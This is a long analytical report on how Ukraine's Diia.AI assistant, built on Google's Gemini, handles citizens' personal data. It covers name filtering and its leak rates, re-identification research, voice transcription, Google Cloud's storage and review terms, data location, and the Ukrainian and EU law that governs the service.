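Many Ukrainians switch between Ukrainian and Russian, often within a sentence. *From Bytes to Borsch* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to Ukrainian, says this is common at almost every level, from everyday talk to statements by presidents. Ukrainians call the everyday mixture *surzhyk*. Mixing the languages can cause language models to make mistakes. *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (2025) found that models answering in Ukrainian were worst at identifying a dish's origin when their training text used its Ukrainian and Russian names about equally.

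Nobody seems to have measured how surzhyk, a mix of Ukrainian and Russian, affects a privacy filter. Vats and colleagues included mixed-language records but left measuring the effect of mixing to later work. Number patterns should be unaffected because digits are the same in both languages, but names are more likely to cause problems. The same woman may be Olena in one sentence and Elena in the next, and a filter that replaces names with codes could treat her as two people or miss one of the spellings.

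One result gives an indirect indication of the size of the effect. When Baroud and colleagues trained a model only on German and tested it on Ukrainian, its F1 for direct identifiers was 0.79, compared with 0.92 for the same kind of model trained on Ukrainian. Russian is far closer to Ukrainian than German is, so the F1 of a filter trained only on Ukrainian would probably drop by less than that on text mixing Ukrainian and Russian. Training the filter on both languages would presumably help.

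### How many identifiers could get through

The ministry had counted about 2 million messages on the portal by May 2026. If one in ten contained a single identifier and the filter found 99% of these identifiers, 2,000 of those 200,000 messages would reach Google with a name, address or number still in them. The one in ten is an assumption, because the ministry has not published how many messages contain identifiers. The 99% is higher than the results in Ukrainian.

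Messages can also contain several identifiers. In the invented example, Olena Melnyk's request for a certificate included her daughter's name, a birth date and an address. If each has a 99% chance of being caught, and missing one doesn't affect the chance of missing another, the chance of catching all three is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. About 3% of such messages would therefore leak at least one identifier, nearly three times the rate for messages that contain only one.

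| Share of identifiers found | Leaking messages, if each has one identifier | Leaking messages, if each has three |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 200 | 600 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 5,900 |
| 95% | 10,000 | 28,500 |
| 90% | 20,000 | 54,200 |

The share of messages with identifiers may be well below one in ten, because most requests are simple. Kitsoft gives the example of a user asking about a tax group. *Дия становится ближе*, Valeriia Koval's (2026) column for 24 Канал, suggests asking which documents are needed to register as a sole proprietor, or how to get a displaced person's certificate. Users don't need to give their names to ask these questions, and Diia already identifies them when they log in. If only one message in a hundred contained an identifier, the 2,000 leaks would fall to 200.

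That is a good argument about the typical user, but it is weaker for people who have to explain a situation that doesn't fit a standard request. They are more likely to be writing about an injury, a destroyed home or lost papers, and a leak would expose more about them than about someone who wants an income certificate.

### What remains after perfect removal

Suppose someone writes: "A drone hit our house in Sadove on 3 March. My husband came back from the front without a leg, and we are staying at my sister's with our three children. What help can we get?" A perfect filter might replace "Sadove" with ADDRESS_1 and "3 March" with DATE_1, but anyone from the village would still know who wrote the message from the details about the house and family.

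A stranger would find it harder to identify the family, and how much harder depends on whether the village's name is left in. Kitsoft lists "addresses" among the things Diia removes, but a filter might not count a village name without a street as an address. Suppose Sadove has 300 households, 20 of them with damaged homes. Two of those 20 include a badly wounded soldier, and only one of the two has three children. Together these details identify one family, even though none of them would alone. Removing the village name prevents this, but then Gemini can't identify the local office to visit, so Diia would have to add it to the answer afterwards.

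Researchers call such details indirect identifiers or quasi-identifiers. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known result on them, which is that postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans. A filter that searches for names will miss such a combination. The risk grows over a long conversation, since each message can add another detail.

Filtering does even less to hide patterns across many messages, because questions can be counted without names. A rise in questions about damaged homes after an attack gives some indication of the damage. Questions about displaced people's certificates show that families are moving, and questions about benefits for wounded soldiers give some indication of casualties. The risk is limited, however, because Google would receive the requests from Diia's servers, so it presumably can't see where each user is, and a message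 reveals a place only if the filter leaves one in. Much of the damage is also public knowledge within hours. The sensitive details are those that don't make the news, such as which kinds of help people in a particular area are asking for and how suddenly the number of requests grows.

### Can a language model work out who wrote a cleaned text?

Working out who wrote a text from scattered clues used to take a patient person. Recent experiments have given the job to LLMs.

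Krčo and colleagues drew people's details from US census survey data and had an LLM write texts about them, such as medical appointments and chatbot conversations. Each text contained one direct identifier and five indirect ones. They cleaned the texts with 12 tools, then asked GPT-4.1 to guess the details. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered the direct identifier, or if the person probably shared the guessed details with fewer than five people in the country.

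| How the details appeared | Re-identified before cleaning | Re-identified after cleaning (average of 12 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 100% | 44% |
| Stated in slang or odd formats | 98% | 69% |
| Only hinted at | 32% | 28% |

Cleaning helped a lot when people wrote in a standard way, and hardly at all when the text only hinted at the details. After cleaning with Presidio, the model re-identified 48% of people from English texts and 88% from Spanish ones, whereas GPT-4.1 cleaned both languages about equally well. These rates are higher than Diia should expect, because Krčo and colleagues picked people with rare combinations of details and used texts of at least 750 words.

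Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews about work, each based on web pages about a real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed the direct identifiers. They then let the models search the web to identify each person. With the five best set-ups, the models named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, 89–97% of the answers the models marked as high-confidence were correct.

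Wen and Li then used Presidio to mask the remaining names and places in 143 interviews where at least one model had identified the person. After the masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The masking had changed less than half a percent of the characters and left in ordinary phrases that revealed who people were, such as a job combined with a project and a period of time.

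Everyone in that experiment had a public web presence, which a pensioner in a village may not have. Wen and Li also tested 1,250 real, anonymised interviews published by Anthropic and found only 43 likely matches, or 3.4%. That is probably a better guide to how often ordinary people can be identified from their words, although those interviews too are much longer than a question to Diia. But Ukrainian families do leave traces online, for instance when local channels report a strike or relatives raise money for a wounded soldier.

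Removing identifiers does not make short texts safe either. In July 2026 the European Commission set out how Alphabet, Google's parent company, must anonymise search data before sharing it with competing search engines. The method drops long queries (over 58 characters in English) and any query containing a word or name that fewer than 50 signed-in users have searched for. Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, examined 4.87 million filtered searches from Ireland and 34.62 million from Spain.

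They still found people, using simple search patterns. The detectors had missed identifiers in unusual formats, and looking up a leftover phone number in WhatsApp could reveal its owner's name and photo. They could also link separate searches to the same person, which in some cases revealed where that person had been. They expect detectors to do worse in languages with other alphabets. Alphabet supplied the data and had proposed a stricter method that the Commission rejected, so the findings support its position. They are still the closest evidence here to Diia's situation, because both involve large numbers of real people typing short requests.

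One experiment had a more reassuring result. *SurrogateShield* (2026) introduces a tool that replaces personal details with substitutes, and tests it by asking a Claude model to recover the originals from 100 messages. The model recovered none, which suggests the substitutes are hard to reverse. But the models in the other experiments didn't need to reverse any substitutes, because they identified people from the rest of the text.

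### Voice

Speech is harder to protect because the filter works on text, so a system must first transcribe the recording. That system receives everything the user said, including names, as well as the user's voice, which can identify them regardless of what they say.

The ministry says ElevenLabs provides the synthetic voice that reads replies aloud. It does not say whose software transcribes the user's speech, or whether that software runs inside the secure perimeter. ElevenLabs also sells transcription, so it may handle that too.

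The ministry's announcement explains that users have to confirm voice mode in the settings before it works, but it doesn't mention what happens to the recordings. It is not known whether anyone keeps the audio, where or for how long. If Diia transcribes speech on its own servers and deletes the audio at once, voice is not much riskier than typing. If the audio goes to an outside company, that company gets the unfiltered request, and the ministry could still truthfully say that Gemini never received it.

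Unless the speech software runs inside the secure perimeter, spoken replies can carry registry data out of Diia even if the text filter works perfectly. According to the ministry, the assistant reads out the same answer that it shows on the screen. If someone has asked about their insurance record, that answer contains registry data, and the speech software needs the complete text to read it aloud.

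Transcription errors can also weaken the filter, because a misheard surname may no longer look like a name. Dialects make such errors more likely. In *Scaling ASR for Hutsul Dialect*, Orlovskyi, Guzii and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of speech from the Carpathian mountains with ElevenLabs, then used a second system to correct the transcripts. Their own specially trained model got 5% to 17% of characters wrong with speakers outside its main training data. Most users speak something closer to standard Ukrainian, so errors should be rarer for them.

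It isn't entirely clear where voice is available. Koval wrote in July that people could already ask the mobile app by voice to check their traffic fines, but in October the ministry was still planning voice in the app for the end of 2026. She may have meant the phone's own dictation, which would send the audio through whatever speech service the phone uses.

The ministry presents voice mode as a help for people who have difficulty typing or reading from a screen. Those users can't easily avoid the extra risk by typing instead.

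## What may Google do with the text it receives?

Under its standard terms for business customers, Google may not train its models on the text that Diia sends to Gemini, but it may store the text temporarily. By default, Google caches requests for up to 24 hours, and it can keep some customers' suspicious-looking messages for up to 90 days. A customer can avoid both only with the right settings and contract.

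### Consumer, developer and business terms

Google offers Gemini under several sets of terms, and the consumer app's are the loosest. According to the company Magic Mirror Security, Google may use people's chats in the app to train its models when the Keep Activity setting is on. When the setting is off, Google doesn't train on the chats but typically keeps them for up to 72 hours.

Developers can also connect their own software to Gemini for free. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* tells these developers not to submit personal information, because human reviewers may read what they send.

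Diia.AI should fall under a third set of terms, those of Google Cloud. In March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine distinguished Vertex AI, where it runs Gemini, from Google AI Studio, where developers test models. However, Kyslyi told Reuters that Google provides free tokens (the pieces of text by which providers charge) for Diia.AI, as Marchandon and Lo Nostro report. If "free" meant the unpaid developer service, Google's reviewers could read citizens' messages. Google is much more likely to be waiving the bill on a cloud account, since the ministry names Vertex AI, but Reuters doesn't specify which terms come with the tokens.

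Google renamed Vertex AI to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's log of contract changes and its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The current terms mention Vertex AI mostly in brackets, as a former name.

### Training

In February the ministry promised that Gemini does not use citizens' data for further training, and Google's standard terms support this. In the Service Specific Terms, which are part of every cloud customer's contract, Google Cloud promises not to train any AI model on a customer's data unless the customer has allowed or requested it. Customer data here includes both the customer's prompts and Gemini's replies. The promise covers all the models Google manages on the platform, including previews, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

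Google added the training restriction in August 2023, before Diia.AI launched in September 2025. Google's log has 19 dated revisions of the Service Specific Terms between the launch and the end of July 2026, most of them about unrelated products. The log lists no change to the restriction's substance since it was added.

The exception for customers who ask for training matters if the ministry fine-tuned Gemini, as Fedorov wrote. Google owns the rights to a fine-tuned model, but only the customer may use it, even after the contract ends. If the training examples included citizens' words, those words could therefore appear in Diia.AI's answers, but not in Gemini's answers to Google's other customers.

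### Storage

The ministry also said that Gemini does not store user data, but Google's service does so by default. The Service Specific Terms bar Google from keeping a prompt outside the customer's account for longer than is "reasonably necessary" to create the reply, unless the customer agrees. But Google's product documentation describes several kinds of storage, including caching, which is on by default.

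Caching lets Google answer faster when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one. When an LLM reads a text, it computes a large set of numbers, which Google can reuse instead of computing them again. This suits an assistant like Diia.AI, which probably sends Gemini the same instructions and service descriptions with every message and repeats the earlier part of the conversation. Google holds the prompts, the replies and the numbers in memory. For some models, it also writes the numbers to disk when memory runs out. It deletes all of this within 24 hours, keeps each customer's cache separate and doesn't train models on the cached data.

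The disk copy consists of numbers rather than readable text, but Google still treats it as stored customer data and lets customers switch it off if their rules forbid such storage. An administrator can do so with one command, or turn off all caching with another, though replies will be slower. A third command displays the current setting, so the ministry could easily find out and publish whether Google caches citizens' messages.

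Other features of the platform store text too, if a customer uses them:

| Feature | What Google stores | How a customer avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | Prompts, replies and numbers computed from them, for up to 24 hours | Switch it off |
| Interactions API, which can keep track of a conversation on Google's side | Prompts, replies and the state of the conversation | Set storage to "false" in every request |
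| Grounding with Google Search, which bases answers on search results | Queries drawn from prompts, and any added context, without a link to the customer or user, for up to 3 days | Use Web Grounding for Enterprise instead |
| Grounding with Google Maps | Prompts, added context and replies, for 30 days | Don't use the feature |
| Request-response logging | Copies of certain requests and replies, in a database table the customer designates | Leave it off, as it is by default |
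| Session resumption in the Live API, for spoken conversations | Text, audio and video, for up to 24 hours | Leave it off, as it is by default |

Caching may be the only one of these features that Diia.AI uses. It might also use Gemini's link to Google Maps, because in May 2025 the ministry promised that the assistant would help people find the nearest office for in-person services. If it does, Google keeps those messages for 30 days, and the ministry can't switch the storage off. But Diia could just as well search the state's own list of offices.

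Diia may choose to store data on Google's cloud, such as request logs or fine-tuning examples. If it later deletes that data, Google has up to 180 days to erase it from its systems under the *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, the part of Google Cloud's contract that covers privacy and security.

### When Google's staff may read a message

According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google uses classifiers to check requests for misuse. If a classifier detects something suspicious that needs investigating, Google may log the customer's prompts and keep them for up to 90 days in the region the customer has chosen. Authorised employees may then read the flagged prompts to decide whether the customer has broken Google's rules. Google may not use the logs for anything else, including training.

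Because Ukraine is at war, people write to the state about drones, explosions, weapons and wounds, and a classifier could mistake some of these messages for misuse. Few questions about routine matters such as residence certificates will look suspicious. Diia's guardrail presumably blocks a few of the war-related messages before they reach Google. If Google flagged a message in which Diia's filter had missed a name, the name could stay in Google's logs for three months, and an employee might read it.

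Google exempts customers from this logging if they have a Google Cloud Master Agreement rather than its standard online terms. Under an earlier version of Google Cloud's page, from before the platform was renamed, Google instead exempted customers with invoiced accounts and let others apply through a form. The current rules for ordinary Gemini models don't mention the form.

What Google stores also depends on the model. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, Google stores all prompts and replies for models it classes as "Advanced AI" for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and staff may review them if necessary. The addendum currently covers models from Anthropic and OpenAI, such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra, but not Gemini Flash. If the ministry had chosen one of the covered models on the same platform, it would have had to accept much more storage by default.

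Outside abuse checks, Google lets its employees, contractors and suppliers access customer data only as "strictly necessary" to carry out the customer's instructions. It binds them to confidentiality and logs their access to its systems. The standard instructions include securing and monitoring the service, so the limit on access is somewhat looser than it sounds. Google Cloud says the suppliers perform limited tasks, such as technical support that a customer has requested. Google gives at least 30 days' notice before a new supplier starts handling customer data. Under the addendum, the only remedy for a customer who objects is to end the contract.

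### Which contract covers Diia.AI?

Neither the ministry's articles of February and March 2026 nor the Reuters report identifies the ministry's contract with Google, so it is unclear whether Google may keep flagged messages.

Some signs suggest that the ministry negotiated its own terms. Google publicised the partnership and supplies the tokens free, which it doesn't do for customers who simply sign up online. Its standard terms also forbid customers to use its generative AI in a service that people under 18 are likely to access, yet the partnership includes AI tools in Mriia, the state's education app. Either those tools are only for adults or Google has agreed to an exception. If the ministry could obtain that exception, it could probably also obtain a master agreement, which would include the exemption from abuse logging. This is a guess about the contract, though, and a master agreement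 wouldn't turn off caching by itself.

Google's obligations also depend on who holds the account. The account holder could be the ministry, the state enterprise that operates Diia, or a company that resells Google's services. When a customer buys through a reseller and keeps its data under the reseller's account, Google's data processing addendum does not apply to that data. Google must instead follow the privacy terms in its agreement with the reseller, which the customer may never have seen.

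### Where Gemini runs

Kyslyi said that Diia.AI reaches Gemini through servers in the European Union. On Google's platform, a customer chooses the location by choosing an endpoint, the web address to which its software sends requests. Google Cloud distinguishes between where it stores data and where it runs the model:

| Endpoint | Where Google runs the model | Where Google can store cached requests |
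|---|---|---|
| EU | Within the EU | Within the EU |
| A single European region, such as Belgium | In that country or elsewhere in the EU, depending on the model | Within the location the customer selected |
| Global | Anywhere in the world | Anywhere in the world |

The global endpoint is useful for a service with millions of users because Google can send each request to whichever data centre has room, but Google does not guarantee where that data centre will be. Even if a customer stores a fine-tuned model in Europe, Google could process every request to it in America or Asia.

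Kyslyi most likely meant that Diia uses an EU endpoint. In that case, Google has promised to run Gemini on citizens' messages only within the EU. But his remark, as reported, would also fit a system in which Diia's own gateway is in the EU and forwards requests to the global endpoint. The name of the endpoint would show which setup Diia uses.

An EU endpoint also has to support the model Diia.AI uses. Google's current list of regional commitments starts at Gemini 2.5, so it no longer includes Gemini 2.0 Flash, the version Fedorov named at the launch. If Google guarantees EU processing for Diia.AI, the assistant has probably moved to a newer version.

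Preview models are Google's own test versions. Unless Google states otherwise, neither its general promise on data location nor its data processing addendum covers them, and it advises customers not to use them for personal data. The ministry calls Diia.AI a beta, but a beta service can run on a finished model.

Processing the text in Europe limits where it goes and affects which laws apply. An authorised Google employee could still read a flagged message, and Google, as an American company, is still subject to orders from the US government.

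### Promises and technical barriers

Most of these protections depend on Google keeping its promises. Google agrees not to train on the text, to delete it on time and to limit who sees it, but it could technically do otherwise. Encrypting messages in transit and on disk protects them from outsiders, but Google has to decrypt them before Gemini can process them.

Promises of this kind still give some assurance, because a cloud company that secretly trained on a government's data would risk losing its other customers. Google also commits to holding a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It pays an independent auditor to examine its security controls at least once a year and report the results in SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports. Customers can read these reports and, where privacy law requires it, send their own auditor, for which Google may charge.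 Google must also tell customers promptly if it discovers a breach.

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation describes Gemini as "certified to the highest security standards". Such certifications concern how Google secures its services, and large cloud companies commonly have them. Auditors who check Google's data centres don't check whether Diia has switched off caching or whether its filter catches a misspelled surname.

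Diia's filter is a technical barrier, so it works even if Google breaks its promises. It protects only the data it removes, such as names, which Google can't store or read because it never receives them.

Customer-managed encryption keys let a customer make its stored data unreadable by withdrawing the key. They would do little to protect Diia's chat messages, because Google doesn't support them for its disk cache or use them for its abuse logs, and no key protects a message while the model is processing it. They are better suited to data stored for months.

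Confidential computing is meant to close that last gap. Special hardware keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory, so the company that owns the machine can't easily read it while a program runs. The hardware can also produce a signed statement of which program is running, and a customer can check it before sending anything. To protect citizens' messages this way, Google would have to run Gemini on such hardware and let the ministry, or someone the ministry trusts, check its design. Google's pages on retention, abuse monitoring and data location don't list confidential computing among the protections for Gemini, and the ministry hasn't mentioned it in its descriptions of Diia.AI's security.

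## Which laws govern the data, and who checks?

Ukraine's 2010 Law on Personal Data Protection governs what Diia.AI does with citizens' messages. The parliamentary ombudsman supervises compliance but can't fine anyone. EU law covers Google's side of the arrangement if Gemini runs on European servers, as Kyslyi indicated it does. How far these laws apply depends on whether a message is still personal data once Diia has removed the names, and the answer can differ for the ministry and for Google.

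### What counts as personal data in Ukraine

DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Ukraine* lists major amendments to the country's data protection law that took effect in December 2012 and January 2014, long before the state built services on language models. *Права людини в епоху штучного інтелекту* ("Human rights in the age of artificial intelligence"), a 2024 guide prepared with the ombudsman's office and the ministry, acknowledges that the law does not account for how AI works.

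Still, some definitions in the Law on Personal Data Protection fit Diia.AI well. The July 2026 text defines personal data as information about a person who is identified or "can be specifically identified". Parliament's research service interprets this as covering only living people. On that reading, if a widow asks about a payment for her husband, who was killed at the front, his name is no longer his personal data, but her message still reveals a good deal about her.

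Like the British government's notice for its chatbot, the Ukrainian law counts depersonalisation as processing, so the law applies to Diia's filter itself.

Depersonalisation also has a stricter meaning in the law than in the ministry's announcements. The law defines it as removing information that allows someone to identify a person "directly or indirectly". A message without names doesn't meet that standard if it mentions a village, an injury and three children that together point to one family. Replacing personal details with codes may not meet it either, because Diia keeps the means to reverse them, and the law's definitions don't mention pseudonymisation.

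The ministry's June 2025 recommendations for AI developers on responsible development define depersonalised data slightly more loosely, as data in which everything that could identify a person has been removed or changed. This allows developers to replace identifiers with codes, but the definition still covers indirect identifiers. So when Fedorov said that citizen data is "depersonalized", he was making a stronger legal claim than that a filter deletes names.

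### Consent and the government decree

Under Article 32 of the constitution, nobody may collect, store, use or spread confidential information about a person without their consent, unless the law allows it and it serves national security, economic welfare or human rights. Under the data law, consent must be voluntary, informed and tied to a stated purpose. Kitsoft says users consent before they start a chat, but someone who agrees to "use the assistant" without learning that text goes to Google has arguably not given informed consent to that transfer.

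The Cabinet of Ministers also changed the portal's rules with decree No. 693, which allows users to get support from artificial intelligence as well as from people, and to learn from it how to use the portal, according to 112.ua's *Cabinet allowed the use of artificial intelligence in «Diia»*. The decree appears to date from around June 2025, when the ministry launched its support consultant based on ChatGPT. The word "support" describes that consultant better than it describes an assistant that issues certificates, although the decree's full wording may be broader than the news summary. The decree concerns the portal, and the app version came about a year later. A Cabinet decree is not an act of parliament, so it would be a weak substitute for consent on its own.

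### What a citizen can ask for

Article 8 of the data law gives people 13 rights, which the ombudsman's summary of them sets out. Several would help someone who wants to know what Diia has done with a message:

- They can ask whether an organisation is processing their data, and must receive an answer, including the data itself, within 30 calendar days.
- They can ask which third parties receive it.
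- They can find out how the automatic processing works.
- They can withdraw their consent, object to the processing, or complain to the ombudsman or a court.

Olena could therefore write to the ministry and ask for the text that Diia sent to Gemini about her daughter. If Diia keeps that text, the reply would show whether Diia deletes names or replaces them. If Diia discards it straight away, the ministry could truthfully say it has nothing to hand over, but it would still have to explain how the filter works. The ministry might argue that the details would help attackers, but a general description would reveal little, and Borniakov has already described the codes in public.

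People also have a right to protection from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them. Diia.AI's current services mostly don't make such decisions. A residence certificate repeats what the registry already contains, and the assistant only passes on traffic fines that the authorities have already imposed. If Gemini wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, and they never apply, the right does little for them because they lost the money without anyone making a decision. The right would matter much more if Diia began to approve or refuse applications by itself.

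### Sending data abroad

Ukrainian law allows an organisation to send personal data abroad if the receiving country protects such data adequately. In 2021 guidance on international agreements, the ombudsman's office says the qualifying countries are the members of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and the countries that have signed Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. The Cabinet can approve others, but in 2021 it had not drawn up a list.

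This is a crude test. In 2021 Russia passed it because it had ratified the convention, while the United States failed because it had not signed.

The legal test for transferring data abroad makes the location of Google's servers important for Diia.AI. If Diia uses an EU endpoint and contracts with one of Google's European companies, the transfer meets the test even when the filter misses a name. With the global endpoint, Google could process the same message in the United States. The ministry would then need another ground that the law accepts, such as the person's unambiguous consent to the transfer.

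### Commercial clouds and the wartime exception

Before 2022, the data law let a public body use only a state or municipal enterprise under its own management as a data processor. That rule would allow the state enterprise Diia, but not Google.

On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament passed the Law on Cloud Services to let public bodies use commercial clouds. The law sets security requirements for companies that serve public bodies and provides for an official list of them. Checking that list for Google, or a company reselling its services, would be a first step in finding out whether Diia.AI runs under the ordinary rules.

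The Cabinet then made a wartime exception in Resolution No. 263 of 12 March 2022, which let ministries and other bodies place state data and public registries in clouds and data centres outside Ukraine while martial law lasted. A copy abroad was safer because Russian missiles could destroy a server room in Kyiv. In June 2026, the European Union's common position on Ukraine's accession still referred to the limits of martial law (European Union, 2026), so the exception, as adopted, had not expired.

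The resolution was written for moving state registries abroad, which raises a different problem from Diia.AI. A ministry that moves a registry abroad still decides who can open it, and can encrypt a backup so that the host can't read it, but Gemini has to process the messages it receives in readable form. It is also unclear whether a citizen's question counts as state data. If it does, the ministry will need another legal basis for using Gemini when martial law ends, unless it relies on the cloud law rather than the wartime exception.

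These rules give the ministry a strong reason to keep personal data away from Google. If Gemini receives no personal data, the restrictions on processors and foreign transfers don't apply. Borniakov said the ministry could not have launched the product without encoding the data. He may have meant these restrictions, but he could equally have meant that the public would not have accepted the product otherwise.

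### When EU law applies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers companies that process personal data as part of the work of an office or other establishment in the EU, wherever their customers are. If Google's European companies handle Diia's messages, they must therefore themselves keep the data secure, report breaches to the ministry and follow the EU's transfer rules when they send a reply containing personal data back to Ukraine.

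Renting computing power in the EU doesn't by itself bring the ministry under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took this position in its 2019 guidelines on the regulation's reach.

A better argument for applying the GDPR directly to the ministry is that the regulation also covers organisations outside the EU that offer services to people in it. Millions of Ukrainians have taken refuge in EU countries since 2022, and they can open Diia there. Parliament's research service cites the GDPR's reach outside the EU as a reason for Ukraine to bring its law into line. Whether the GDPR applies would depend largely on whether Diia targets people in the EU or serves Ukrainian citizens wherever they are. Even if a regulator decided that it applied, the regulator could hardly fine another state's government, since international law largely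 shields states from such measures.

### The EU court's ruling on coded comments

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has ruled on an arrangement much like Diia's. *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, arose from the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, wiped out the investments of the bank's shareholders and some of its creditors. It then invited them to comment before it decided whether to compensate them.

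People registered and proved who they were, then typed their comments into a separate form. The SRB gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Deloitte could see the comments and codes but not the registration data, so only the SRB could connect a comment with a name.

Five people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The EDPS agreed. The SRB challenged the decision in the EU's General Court and won in 2023, because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify the commenters. The EDPS appealed, and the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and sent the case back to the General Court.

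The judges held that a comment expressing someone's opinion is information about its author, without the need for further analysis. They rejected the EDPS's view that coded data is always personal data for everyone who holds it. It may not be personal data for a recipient such as Deloitte if the recipient can't undo the coding or identify people in other ways, such as by combining the comments with other information. But they also held that the duty to inform people depends on the position of the organisation that collects the data. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it should have told them about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

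The court was interpreting the privacy regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. The ruling doesn't bind Ukraine, but Ukraine has promised to adopt the EU's rules before it joins. The table applies the court's reasoning to the invented messages from earlier sections.

| Text that reaches Google | For the ministry | For Google |
|---|---|---|
| "I need a residence certificate for my daughter. We moved last month." | Personal data | Probably not personal data |
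| The message about the drone strike and the wounded husband, with the village named | Personal data | Possibly personal data, because the details fit one family |
| Any message in which the filter missed a full name and address | Personal data | Personal data |

The middle column is the same in every row because the portal saves each chat under the user's account. Diia can match a filtered message with the original whether it replaced or deleted the names.

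Whether messages count as personal data for Google depends on what it could reasonably do to identify someone. EU courts disregard methods that are illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Wen and Li's experiment, in which models with web search identified people from anonymised interviews, suggests that the labour required is shrinking. Google has a search engine and models that could do this, though it has promised to use customers' data only as they instruct. Since Google can't tell in advance which messages identify someone, the safe course is to treat them all as personal data, which its standard contract already allows.

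The comparison with Deloitte is imperfect because Deloitte received the comments as an independent valuer, while Google handles messages on the ministry's instructions. A lawyer could argue that a company acting for the ministry should not be allowed to treat the data as anonymous when the ministry can't, and the judgment does not settle that point.

The part of the ruling about informing people is the most awkward for the ministry, because by the court's reasoning it would have to tell users that Google receives their messages, even if Google could never identify anyone. Ukrainian law similarly requires an organisation to tell people who will receive their data when collecting it from them. The ministry has named Gemini in press releases, but users may never have read one, a problem it could solve by adding a sentence to the consent screen.

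In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if someone else can. The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the change, arguing that it went well beyond the court's ruling. The change would help Google more than the ministry, which can identify its users under either definition.

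### Rules for artificial intelligence

Ukraine is still drafting its own AI law. A working group in parliament is using the EU's AI Act as a guide but does not intend to copy it blindly, according to *Google допомагає Мінцифрі інтегрувати штучний інтелект у державні сервіси*, Компьютерное Обозрение's report on a meeting between the ministry and Google in May 2026. Until parliament passes the law, developers have mainly the ministry's voluntary recommendations to follow.

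The AI Act classifies systems by use. It treats a system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to judge people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. Diia.AI explains benefits and issues certificates, so it would probably fall outside that category. Its main duty would be to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, which its name already does. The Act also requires the makers of synthetic speech to mark it so that software can detect it, which would affect the voice mode.

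The plan for Diia to suggest programmes based on registry data comes closer to the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The software would only be giving information if it told a student that a grant exists, but it would be judging eligibility if it worked out from the student's records that they qualify and an official relied on the result. The ministry would then have to assess the effects on people's rights before using the system, keep logs and arrange for human oversight. The Act exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, which includes evaluating someone's economic situation from their data.

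The Act can also apply to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. In theory, Diia.AI might fall under the Act when a refugee in Poland asks it about a benefit, but enforcing the Act against a foreign ministry would be as hard as enforcing the GDPR.

Courts can stop a state system even without an AI law. The 2024 guide describes SyRI, Dutch software that combined people's records to detect welfare fraud. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled it unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because it was opaque and collected too much data. The convention also binds Ukraine. Unlike SyRI, an assistant that answers questions doesn't single people out for suspicion, but the court's objection to secrecy would apply to any system whose users can't find out what happens to their data.

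### Who supervises the ministry

The ombudsman, officially the Ukrainian Parliament Commissioner for Human Rights, enforces the data law. The office can inspect organisations and order them to correct violations. To have an offender fined, it must draw up a formal record of the offence and send it to a court.

In 2025 the office received 2,262 appeals about personal data, of which 1,422 alleged unlawful processing, according to ZMINA's *Ukraine lacks independent regulator for personal data protection, shadow report concludes* (2026). It carried out 98 inspections and issued 75 orders. It drew up no records of administrative offences, so none of these cases could have led to a fine through that route. But it passed material to investigators, who registered 35 violations as possible crimes.

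These figures cover public bodies and companies across the whole country and don't show how many cases concerned Diia. The civil society shadow report attributes the weak enforcement to the division of work between the ombudsman and Ukraine's overloaded courts. This is probably part of the reason, but it can't explain the missing records, because the ombudsman's office draws those up itself.

Yulia Derkachenko, the ombudsman's representative for information rights, said in May 2026 that supervising data protection "is not a natural" role for the office, according to ZMINA's *Ukraine to establish new personal data protection agency* (2026). The ombudsman received more than 152,000 appeals of all kinds in 2025, so privacy complaints compete for attention with every other human rights issue in a country at war. The office would also need engineers to test whether Diia's filter works.

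Two bills would change this. Bill 8153 would replace the data law with one modelled on the GDPR, and bill 6177 would create an independent commission to enforce it. Neither has moved quickly:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Members of parliament register bill 6177 |
| October 2022 | Bill 8153 follows |
| November 2024 | Parliament passes bill 8153 at first reading |
| December 2025 | Parliament's human rights committee discusses preparing bill 8153 for second reading |
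| June 2026 | Bill 8153 is still under revision, and the EU calls for swift adoption of both bills |
| October 2026 | The shadow report finds that bill 6177 has not advanced in five years |

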